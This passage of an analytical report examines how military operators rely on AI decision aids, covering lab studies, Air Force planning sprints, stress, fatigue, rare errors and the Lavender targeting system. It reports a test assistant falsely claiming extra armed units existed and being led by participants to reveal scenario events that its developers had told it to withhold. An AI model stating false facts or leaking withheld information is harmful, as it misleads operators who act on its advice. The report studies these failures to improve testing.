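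At high demand, the ten participants left about 23 of 140 threats uninvestigated without the assistant and about 46 with it. The paired comparison gives a corrected p value of .006 and implies a 95% range of roughly 8 to 25 percentage points for the increase in the share left uninvestigated. At low demand, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

This may be because the assistant drew participants' gaze away from the other two windows. At high demand, they spent 92 seconds looking at the assistant and 102 fewer seconds looking at the other windows. They typed only about one specific question per run and answered about four of the assistant's prompts with a yes or no, so most of that time went to reading its suggestions, which were long sentences. The assistant was also a poor source of information about new threats, because its suggestions depended largely on events that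 units had already reported.

The number of resolved threats hardly changed, at 59 of 140 without the assistant and 58 with it. Perhaps the advice helped participants finish handling the threats they had started on, which made up for the ones they missed. But participants had only one unit of each type, which may have limited how many threats they could resolve in either case. The average time to investigate a threat was also the same at high demand, about 73 seconds, but that average excludes the main problem, which was threats that nobody investigated.

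Some figures in Price and colleagues' analysis of variance cannot be right. For example, they report an F value of 0.37 with a p value of .001, when the p value should be about .55. The paired comparisons are safer to rely on because their results are consistent with their p values.

The results give less support to the paper's statement that the assistant worsened workload, usability and trust. Average workload was higher with the assistant at both levels of demand, but in paired comparisons it differed significantly only between low and high demand. Usability did not differ significantly between runs with and without the assistant. Participants rated their trust only after runs with the assistant, so the ratings cannot show that its presence lowered trust.

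Trust fell from 70.0 at low demand to 52.5 at high demand, and ratings of the assistant's reliability and competence fell from 79.5 to 62.0. Only the second drop would remain statistically significant under the correction the researchers applied to their other comparisons. Participants looked at the assistant for a similar amount of time in both conditions, even though they rated it as less reliable when demand was high.

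Most of the suggestions looked credible to the research team, but some answers were false. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When a participant asked whether more armed units could deal with a threat, it replied, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available," although its instructions listed only one. An operator who believed this might commit the only armed unit to a minor threat and expect another to be free.

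Participants could also get the assistant to reveal upcoming events, because the first agent had read the scenario files. The developers had instructed it not to reveal them, but the instruction did not always work. A testbed should keep future events out of the assistant's data, since otherwise a participant who asked about a threat may appear to have anticipated it.

The experiment included no planted errors, and the researchers neither scored the advice for accuracy nor measured how often people followed it, so it provides evidence about distraction but not over-reliance. The size of the effect may also be specific to these participants, who were learning the simulation and the assistant at the same time. The assistant had little chance to help, because participants could deal with most threats by sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. It also had no data on where the units were,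 so it could not identify the closest one.

### Cues that follow the commander's gaze

An interface can also direct attention without adding much to read. *Eyes on the Mission* tested this in the convoy command centre with an eye tracker. If the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important change, the map display showed a warning. For example, a message appeared when the enemy destroyed a drone, and a red box flashed around a strike that was running late.

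The 25 participants were students with military training or ties, mostly from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. Each commanded one mission with the cues and one without, in a counterbalanced order, and nobody told them which was which. The eye tracker could not be calibrated for two participants in the mission with cues, leaving 23 with complete data.

Scores were significantly higher with the cues (F = 7.19, p = .013). This F value implies a partial eta squared of about 0.24, so the cues account for roughly a quarter of the variation not explained by the other effects in the model. But the benefit was clear only among students who did the mission without cues first (p < .001). Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions (p = .770).

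Practice could explain this pattern even if the cues helped both groups equally. Suppose the cues add six points and practice adds five. Students who start without cues gain 11 points in their second mission, when they have both cues and practice. Students who start with cues score only one point higher with them, because they have had practice by the time they do the mission without cues. The average over the two orders still gives the correct six points. But the same pattern would appear if cues helped only people who already knew the task. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate groups with equal practice.

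The gaze results are less secure. With the cues, students looked at the convoy's health bar for a median of 13.2 seconds, compared with 19.0 without them (r = .41, p = .046), and the average length of each look fell from 336 to 301 milliseconds (r = .52, p = .012). These effects are medium to large, but the researchers made 16 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction. The researchers also acknowledge that students may have watched the bar more without cues because the convoy was losing health faster.

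The cues did not significantly change how soon students made a decision after an interruption. In interviews, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. The paper suggests that the cues were unobtrusive and may have worked unconsciously. How the cues worked still needs investigation, because some students said they used the messages to decide where to send drones. These students may have read the warnings without realising that the warnings depended on where they were looking.

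In this test every cue pointed to a real event. A fielded version would depend on sensors and software that miss some events, and a commander who had learned to wait for a flashing box might stop scanning the rest of the map. A test for this error of omission would withhold the cue for some important events. The system would also give no warning to a commander who looked at the timeline while thinking about something else.

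A cue can also appear outside the commander's view, so Jei and colleagues then tested the version with sound. The gaze-based cues and the CAE assistant suggest different uses for software in a busy room. The assistant gave an answer that people had to read whether or not they needed help, whereas the cues appeared only when the commander had apparently missed something, and the commander still made the decision.

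### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested planning software with military crews in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools. Software teams watch them, then spend two weeks building AI tools for one part of the job while the battle managers test successive versions.

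In the first sprint, in April 2025, crews chose what to do about an object, such as attacking it or sending help. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was about the same as the humans'. But crews worked first without the software and then with it, so practice may explain some of the speedup.

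The task in DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to choose a weapon to use against a target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that an algorithm took about eight seconds to generate options, compared with 16 minutes for the operators. The algorithm produced ten options and the operators three, but not all ten were workable. One kind of mistake was proposing an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would stop it from working.

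Other official figures for the same sprint are hard to reconcile with these. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the software was 16 times faster and gave a thirtyfold increase in the number of solutions. But eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, and ten solutions is only about three times as many as three. The figures may come from different tools or different ways of counting. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance.

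In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations. The simulation did not fully model weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure.

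In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger event called MASH. Software from different companies identified possible actions, matched weapons to them and built plans around the results. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a battle manager said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis was still under way but early trends again showed faster decisions.

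In another sprint in July 2026, companies built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew. The lead researcher said that a well-designed team of humans and machines could free an operator's cognitive resources, but the account doesn't give the workload scores needed to support that claim after the CAE result. Ohlund said future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make it harder to score plans simply as valid or invalid.

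### Why good options do not show good checking

The published DASH results describe how quickly software produces options and how many of those options are sound. They do not give the share of unsound options that crews approved, although the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without AI. The error rate for the software's list does not measure how often the option a battle manager picks from it is unsound.

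Suppose an unaided crew completes one plan an hour, and one plan in ten is unworkable. With software it completes five an hour, but 30% of the software's first choices are unworkable. If the crew replaces every unworkable choice it catches with a good one, it must catch two thirds of them to keep its error rate at 10%. To avoid sending out more unworkable plans per hour than before, it must catch 93%. Even if only 3% of the software's choices were unworkable, the crew would have to catch a third of them to avoid increasing the number of unworkable plans per hour. A commander needs to know how many unworkable choices the crew catches to judge whether the extra good plans are worth any extra unworkable ones.

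Generating more options does not make them easier to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem. In practice the software ranks its options and the operator looks at the first few, so their accuracy matters more than that of the whole list. A mediocre list can be safe if it is ranked well, but a bad ranking can put an unsuitable option first, such as the infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

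The sprints would be a good place to test whether crews check the AI's recommendations, because the mistakes already exist. Organisers could show two groups of crews a ranking with an infrared-guided weapon first, then tell one group to expect clear skies and the other thick cloud, to see whether the weather report changes their choice.

Operators in the sprints may also check plans more carefully than they would at work. In MASH, the organisers asked them to stress-test the software's logic and find its limitations, with the developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it primes operators to look for mistakes, and a crew using the finished product on a long night shift would have no such prompt. Operators reportedly came to trust the tools more, but that does not show how well they checked the plans.

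### The best tool against the average crew

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons to be cautious about assuming that human plans are valid only 48% of the time in ordinary operations. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and deliberately put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. If the 48% rate did hold in ordinary operations, software that was right 97% of the time would be an improvement even if crews approved its plans carelessly.

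Humans and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use. This is a legitimate advantage of software, which retains details such as a missile's range under pressure. But crews might have done better with the material rearranged for them, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of well-prepared data.

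Selecting the best result also overstates the software's performance, because chance alone will put one of the seven teams on top. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 80% of their plans valid in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each. On average, the best of the seven would score about 89%. Comparing that figure with the average for all the human crews would make the gap about nine percentage points too large.

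The Air Force has good reason to look for the best tool, since it does not have to buy an average one. It could choose a winner on one set of problems and then publish that tool's score on a fresh set, which would remove most of the effect of luck. The comparable human score would come from experienced crews working on familiar problems, or from the best crew selected in the same way. Testing those crews with the chosen tool would show whether people add anything to it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational planning staffs, according to Ohlund, so there was still time to make that comparison.

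### When an operator has time to reflect

In the CAE study, participants looked at the assistant for about 22 seconds per threat at low demand and less than seven seconds at high demand. A typical suggestion, to send a guard to a lost civilian, is 20 words long and takes about five seconds to read. That leaves almost no time to compare the suggestion with the map or ask a question about it. A forcing interface that made participants study each threat for 15 seconds before showing advice would take up about a third of the 43 seconds between threats.

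The students in the convoy experiment had slightly more freedom. After an interruption, they typically made their first decision in four or five seconds when only one action made sense, and in seven to eleven seconds when several were possible. But they could also stop the convoy to give themselves time to think, although it lost health if it stood still for too long. An interface could suggest a safe pause like this when the evidence is unclear. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot pause, so it must do most of its thinking beforehand, for example by deciding which warnings justify firing.

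The order in which people see advice matters more when they are in a hurry. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency medicine, discusses an experiment in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer and were more willing to change theirs when they had more time. Another experiment suggests that people under time pressure stick with a recommendation they see at the start. People in a hurry could therefore keep a hasty answer of their own if they decide first, or accept a wrong one from the AI if they see its advice first. A third experiment suggests that giving advice first may better balance speed and accuracy under time pressure, which is a reason to keep decide-first interfaces for slower work.

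More time doesn't guarantee that operators will better judge when to rely on AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer deliberation was associated with more rejection of both wrong and right advice. This correlation may arise because people take longer over cases that confuse them. Still, it suggests that operators need evidence they can use during the extra time, such as the weather over the target.

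Planning software could provide that time. If it cut planning from 50 minutes to ten, a crew could spend 20 minutes checking the plan and still finish sooner. The battle manager in MASH instead described completing five or six tasks in the time one used to take, which leaves about ten minutes for each, including the time needed to read the options. The share of the saved time spent on checking depends on how many tasks commanders assign, and sometimes on how fast the enemy is moving.

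The sprints could measure this trade-off. Every crew would use the same software and meet the same planted errors, but some would receive a new task every 10 minutes and others every 20. If crews at the slower pace caught 80% of the unworkable plans and those at the faster pace caught 40%, the Air Force could weigh the extra plans against the extra mistakes. A third group could work at the faster pace with a second battle manager who only checked plans, to test whether the extra person made up for the lost time.

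## What a simulation leaves out of a combat decision

The Air Force can add time pressure to a planning sprint by handing out tasks faster, but it can't add the possibility that a bad plan will kill someone. It would also struggle to recreate the sixth month of night shifts or an enemy who has studied the software. Each of these missing conditions could make operators rely on AI more or less than they did in the test, and some could change which interface is better.

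### Realistic equipment and realistic decisions

Suppose an army copies a command post in detail, with real consoles, maps and radio traffic. It then gives the crew software that is wrong one time in five, warns them about the errors, and asks for decisions that affect nobody. Physical fidelity is high, but psychological fidelity is low, because officers looking for mistakes think differently from officers whose software has been right for months. A laptop test with one bad recommendation after three weeks of good ones might better predict how the second group behaves.

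Physical details matter when they change what people do. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached police officers with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. Officers who had to shoot fired earlier when the suspect held the electrical knife, but the threat made no such difference when they only said when they would shoot. A testbed that asks military officers whether they would approve a strike might therefore miss an effect that appears when they have to give the order, although approving a strike from a distance is very different from facing an approaching knife.

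### Fear and real consequences

*Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) describes a video test in which 36 police officers faced suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. In the high-anxiety version, the researchers switched on a cannon that could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers. The officers then shot at surrendering suspects more often, and they shot less accurately. Their gaze did not seem to change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat than on what they could see.

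No AI advised these officers, but a label such as "rifle" also creates an expectation. A frightened gunner might accept that label too readily (over-reliance) and reject a correct "camera" label (under-reliance). A test that averaged reliance across both labels could show no effect of fear. Fear may also affect how much force people use. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that more anxious officers scored lower on the proportionality of the force they used during an arrest, though this is a correlation.

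Many users of decision-support systems are far from the fighting and have less reason to fear for their lives, but their decisions can kill people and lead to an inquiry. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to share the blame. This would make over-reliance worse in war than in a test, where there is no blame to share. Fear of an inquiry could instead make an officer check more carefully. The Israeli replica study points towards caution, but the civilian deaths in it were imaginary.

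Experiments with rewards suggest that stakes can help people notice rare things. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did. To study decisions made in mortal danger, researchers mostly have to rely on people's memories. Harris, Eccles and colleagues (2016), in *‘Gun! Gun! Gun!’*, asked skilled police officers to recall what they were thinking during real life-threatening events. Researchers can use such accounts to decide what to test, but not to compare two interfaces under the same conditions.

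### Fatigue and months of routine use

A tired operator might accept advice to save effort, or check it more carefully because they know they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 36 active-duty US military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. All were formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle.

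| | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Average time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Neither kind of reliance error clearly changed, but the operators became worse at judging when they were right. Their score for how well confidence separated correct detections from false alarms fell from 0.75 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. This matters because the Navy uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or neutralise a threat.

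Operators always did their sleep-deprived sessions last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. They also searched without the software only when rested, so the experiment can't show whether the software would have helped them more or less at seven in the morning after a night without sleep than it did when they were rested.

One day awake is also weak evidence about months of routine use. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) identified a way over-reliance could build up. Their 73 participants monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two mistakes. Trust fell among people who noticed a mistake and rose among those who didn't. An operator who never learns the truth about a target will remember an undetected error as another success, and may check the next recommendation less carefully.

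Long use could also weaken operators' ability to check the software. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry among ethicists about "moral deskilling", in which people who regularly leave ethical decisions to software lose the ability to make them. Their experiment, with 12 short clips per person, was far too brief to test this. But experience could also help operators judge when to rely on the software, if they learn that it fails in fog or mistakes lorries for launchers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone tells operators when the software was wrong.

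### Rare errors

Good software makes far fewer errors than researchers plant in a test, and this can change which interface is better even if operators behave as they did in the test. Interfaces A and B tied when one recommendation in five was wrong. The over-reliance rate was 70% with A and 30% with B, and the under-reliance rate was 5% with A and 15% with B.

If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, 10,000 recommendations contain 100 errors. Operators using B would stop 40 more of these errors than operators using A, but they would also reject 990 more correct recommendations. B would be the better choice only if accepting wrong advice were at least 25 times as bad as rejecting right advice. In the original test, B was the better choice if accepting wrong advice was any worse than rejecting right advice. Researchers can make this correction for any test that reports how often operators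 accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

Operators' behaviour probably changes as well. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and others found in the first experiment on the effect that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

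*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large). Their ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by d', did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower, but the larger studies also found a shift in the same direction.

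If software mistakes work like rare targets, operators in the field will be more inclined to accept advice than operators in a testbed, but about as good at telling right advice from wrong. The d' from a test would then be a better guide to the field than its over-reliance rate. This is an inference from visual search. Sibley and colleagues studied a task closer to supervising software. Only 34% of their participants caught the one target the automation missed, and 67% caught its one false alarm. But they had no comparison group with frequent errors, so their results don't show how much the rarity of errors contributed.

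Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when participants learned after every image whether they were right, which a targeting analyst rarely finds out. They also describe sorting tasks in which people who received no feedback showed the opposite effect, broadening a category to include more as real examples became rarer. An analyst who has seen no launchers for a week might therefore start mistaking lorries for launchers and accept wrong "launcher" labels.

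The danger is clearer when software fails to mark a rare target. *The message matters* reviews experiments on cancer screening in which an aid highlighted suspicious areas. When the aid failed to mark a cancer, people missed it more often than they did with no aid.

### Who takes part, and who is watching

Participants know that researchers are recording them, which probably makes them more careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall but didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect. A testbed may therefore overstate how well operators check advice on an ordinary day. Military systems also log what operators do, but an analyst who has never heard of anyone reading the logs may soon forget about them.

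Results from civilians and cadets may show that a problem exists among professionals, but they are a poor guide to how large it is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research that found that both experts and novices monitored automation too little. However, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as matched civilians, and serving crews could differ from cadets by just as much.

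Testing an interface on inexperienced participants can also mislead researchers. If the participants are students who don't know what a launcher looks like in a thermal image, researchers could find no benefit from providing one, and the army might then remove the feature its analysts needed most.

### Rank, orders and the team

The cadets and the Australian trainees answered alone, with no superior waiting for their answers. In a headquarters, an analyst may have to reject a recommendation that a colonel has already seen and liked. Over-reliance would probably be worse there than in a solitary test, because rejecting the recommendation may mean an argument and accepting it needs no explanation. A commander known for distrusting the software could have the opposite effect.

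A team can catch one person's mistake, but only if its members check separately. If an analyst reads the software's label aloud, a second officer enters it on the map and a third repeats it to the commander, all three are passing on the same guess. Even separate reports can agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026) recalls this happening in a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which two Rangers were wounded. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having a second person search the same images reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

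These experiments used ordinary search tasks. A testbed could measure how rank affects reliance by having a senior officer endorse a random half of the software's recommendations, both right and wrong, before a junior officer decides.

### An enemy who deceives the sensors

In most testbeds, the software makes mistakes by accident, and the operator has a fair chance of noticing them. In combat, an enemy tries to cause mistakes that the operator will not notice. For example, the classifier could mistake an inflatable launcher with a heater inside for a real one, and the video and thermal image could seem to confirm the label. An operator who checked all the evidence would then accept the wrong label with more confidence than one who checked none.

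Deception can therefore lead operators to accept wrong advice more often without making them less careful. It also weakens some interfaces more than others, because displaying supporting evidence helps only when at least some of the evidence is genuine. An enemy might instead aim for under-reliance, by provoking so many obvious false alarms that crews start to ignore the software. None of the experiments on AI advice described so far included an opponent trying to fool the AI, so the size of these effects is unknown.

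### Decisions with no agreed answer

Under the principle of proportionality in international humanitarian law, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether experts agree on this. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics specialising in law or ethics, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

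The academics and officers responded more sensibly to the relevant facts than the ordinary citizens did, but neither expert group reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

A testbed that marks one answer as correct in such a case measures agreement with its designers. If the designers are stricter than the operator, a considered decision to accept the software's advice will count as over-reliance. Designers can avoid this problem by using only clear cases, as the Australian team did, but people may need advice least when the answer is obvious. Dobos and colleagues themselves call for more stressful simulations in which the right choice is harder to see.

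Even without an agreed answer, researchers can study how officers make these decisions. They could give officers the same scenario and randomly vary the software's estimate of how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. If officers shown an estimate of five settle on six, on average, and those shown 15 settle on 12, the change in the estimate has shifted their average answer by six deaths, whichever figure is right. Researchers could also plant a factual error, such as an occupancy report from before a school reopened, and record whether officers notice it. This approach fits the argument of Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute that, in the absence of agreement, proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it.

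### When a simple test can still pick the better interface

A military choosing between two displays may not need to know exactly how often its crews will accept bad advice in war. That would require a test with absolute validity, meaning that its error rates match those in the field. Relative validity, meaning that the better display in the test is also the better one in the field, may be enough. If fear in combat adds ten percentage points to the error rate with both displays, a test without that fear will understate both rates, but the same display will have the lower rate in the test and in the field.

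Some evidence suggests that rankings can carry over between very different tasks. In the nutrition experiment, making people judge before accepting advice helped them when the AI was wrong and seems to have hurt them a little when it was right. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a similar pattern for rare cancers in mammograms. People who searched first and then saw the aid's markings missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the markings at once. But when the aid was right, they missed 11%, compared with 6% for the other group. The nutrition experiment, in which online workers judged photographs of meals, was therefore a fair guide to results in a task with much rarer targets.

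A simulation can rank two interfaces wrongly if a factor it leaves out affects them differently. An interface that leads by five points in the test would lose that lead in the field if the missing factor lowered its score by at least five points more than the other's. A narrow lead in the test is therefore much weaker evidence of better field performance than a wide one.

In an invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. One interface shows each recommendation immediately, and the other makes operators decide first.

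| | Advice at once, unhurried | Decide first, unhurried | Advice at once, hurried | Decide first, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, of 80 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 88% | 80% | 65% |

Without time pressure, operators who answer before seeing the software's advice are right 80% of the time. They disagree with the software in 32 cases, look again, and settle three quarters of them correctly, which raises their score to 88%. Under time pressure, only 60% of their first answers are right, and they have no time to look again. They disagree with the software in 44 cases and keep their own answer in three quarters of them, whether it is right or wrong.

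Hurried operators who see the advice at once accept almost all of it, so their score falls only four points, to the software's own 80%. The decide-first group, which led by four points in the unhurried test, loses 23 points under time pressure and ends up 15 points behind.

When people are in a hurry, they still accept fewer of the software's mistakes with the decide-first interface, 11 against 18. That interface remains the better choice if accepting wrong advice is more than about three times as bad as rejecting right advice. An army might reasonably use it for air strikes but not for missile defence.

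*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) shows that time pressure can affect some interfaces more than others. In its experiment, 316 participants solved logic puzzles to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before deciding were faster and over-relied on it more than people in the other conditions. The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure, so an untimed test would have missed it.

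In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people each worked both with and without a visible timer. Once they had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timer disappeared. A testbed that gives every operator a hurried session and then a calm one may therefore show no effect of time pressure, because habits from the hurried session carry over.

Researchers can often predict which missing factors could distort a comparison of interfaces by considering what each interface requires of the operator. Fatigue is a particular problem for a display that takes effort to use, and enemy deception for one that relies on sensor evidence. Being watched is less likely to reverse a ranking, but it may make participants more careful, so an interface that lets careless people skip the evidence looks better than it is.

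### Adding some of what is missing

Researchers can induce moderate stress safely. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. Anxiety made all of them less accurate at first, but officers who then trained against an opponent who fired back no longer showed this drop afterwards. A testbed could use a similar threat while operators receive AI advice. However, the threat of being hit by a soap cartridge is far less frightening than the threat of death, and the method makes little sense for an analyst at a desk.

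No ethics board should allow researchers to create real guilt by letting an operator believe that a simulated strike had killed real people, because that could cause lasting harm. Fatigue research also needs safeguards. Smith and colleagues had approval from a review board, let participants withdraw without penalty, gave women a pregnancy test before the night without sleep, and had someone who was awake drive each person home. Participants also needed permission from their officer in charge. This protects the unit's work, but a superior learns who has volunteered, and a soldier may find it hard to refuse a study that the superior supports.

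Planting hidden errors in routine work could address rarity, habit and awareness of being observed all at once. Airport security already uses a similar method, which Becker and colleagues describe. The system, mandatory in many countries, projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. A military could put false labels into analysts' ordinary training shifts over several months, but the analysts would need to consent in advance to errors at unknown times. It should never put false labels into a live targeting system, where someone might act on one before anyone could explain that it was planted.

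Planted errors also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter T, and the students found more of the real targets after the researchers added trials with known targets and feedback. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. An analyst who sees many false launcher labels may therefore get better at catching those but still miss a false radar label, and the test would overstate how careful the analyst is.

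Planting targets does not completely stop people from missing real ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

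Experiencing failures in training may have similarly narrow effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an alarm system failing to warn them, and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who experienced the failures later made fewer errors of omission, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others. A crew that has practised with a system that misses targets may therefore still need practice with one that reports false targets.

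An army could study deception by letting an opposing team choose the decoys and camouflage. The team should know what the software and operators can see, as a capable enemy might, and have a reason to win. But if it adapts to each crew, no two crews will face the same deception, which makes a comparison of interfaces less fair. The army could instead have the team develop its best tricks against a pilot group, then record them and show the same ones to every crew. The results would still be limited to the tricks that team thought of, and a real enemy may use others.

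Serving crews would make any of these tests more convincing, but few are available. Testing whether a missing factor reverses the ranking of two interfaces takes at least four conditions, because each interface must be tested with and without the factor. If each participant sees only one condition, detecting a change in the gap between the interfaces takes about four times as many people as detecting a gap of the same size in a single setting. A comparison that needs 80 operators in a quiet room would need about 320 to detect whether fatigue changes the gap by the same amount. As with the tests of deciding first, civilians could take part in the initial screening, and serving crews could then test the one or two factors most likely to reverse the choice.

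## Checking test results against real operations

Once a military fields a decision-support system, researchers can compare the decisions operators make in operations with the behaviour they saw in the testbed. The comparison is difficult because, unlike in a testbed, researchers did not plant the system's errors and often nobody knows the right answer. Most of the public evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American war against Iran that began in February 2026.

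### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli military used software called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. He based his report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to Abraham, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and judged about 90% of them correct. After that, it let officers adopt Lavender's output without examining the raw intelligence behind it.

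The Israel Defense Forces disputed this in a statement to The Guardian, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that they used AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. They also said their directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and had cut this to one when the war began. Requiring one piece is still a stronger check than looking only at the target's sex.

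The accounts may conflict partly because they describe different things. A directive can require an independent examination that a busy unit skips, and the 20 seconds may have been one officer's share of a process in which someone else looked for corroboration. The 20-second figure comes from one person's recollection, and no public log shows how typical it was.

A short decision time also does not show how many of the wrong names the officer would have stopped. If one name in ten was wrong and the officer checked only whether the target was male, the officer would have rejected the women but approved every man the software had mistaken for a militant, even after spending twenty minutes on the check.

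### How averse officers can approve almost everything

In the Israeli replica study, military personnel were warier of intelligence from software than from human analysts, whereas officers in real operations approved Lavender's targets in seconds. The study's participants were free to say no, but an officer in a targeting unit may not be, which could explain the difference.

If Abraham's account is right, commanders had already decided how far to rely on Lavender when they accepted the results of the sample, so an officer who preferred an analyst's judgement did not have that choice. Abraham also reported that the army had authorised in advance the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In the experiment, heavy collateral damage made participants especially wary of the software, but a fixed allowance takes much of the judgement about acceptable collateral damage away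 from the individual.

Quotas have a similar effect. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets. Checking is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss, on average, than the delay causes, and a quota makes delay more harmful. Suppose a unit loses 100 points for each missed error, a check finds 80% of errors, and the unit loses ten points for each ten-minute check because it falls behind its quota. An officer who thinks 10% of the software's targets are wrong expects a check to save eight points. A more distrustful officer who puts the figure at 12% expects it to save 9.6. Both figures are below ten, so neither officer will check, and their logs will look the same despite their different opinions of the software.

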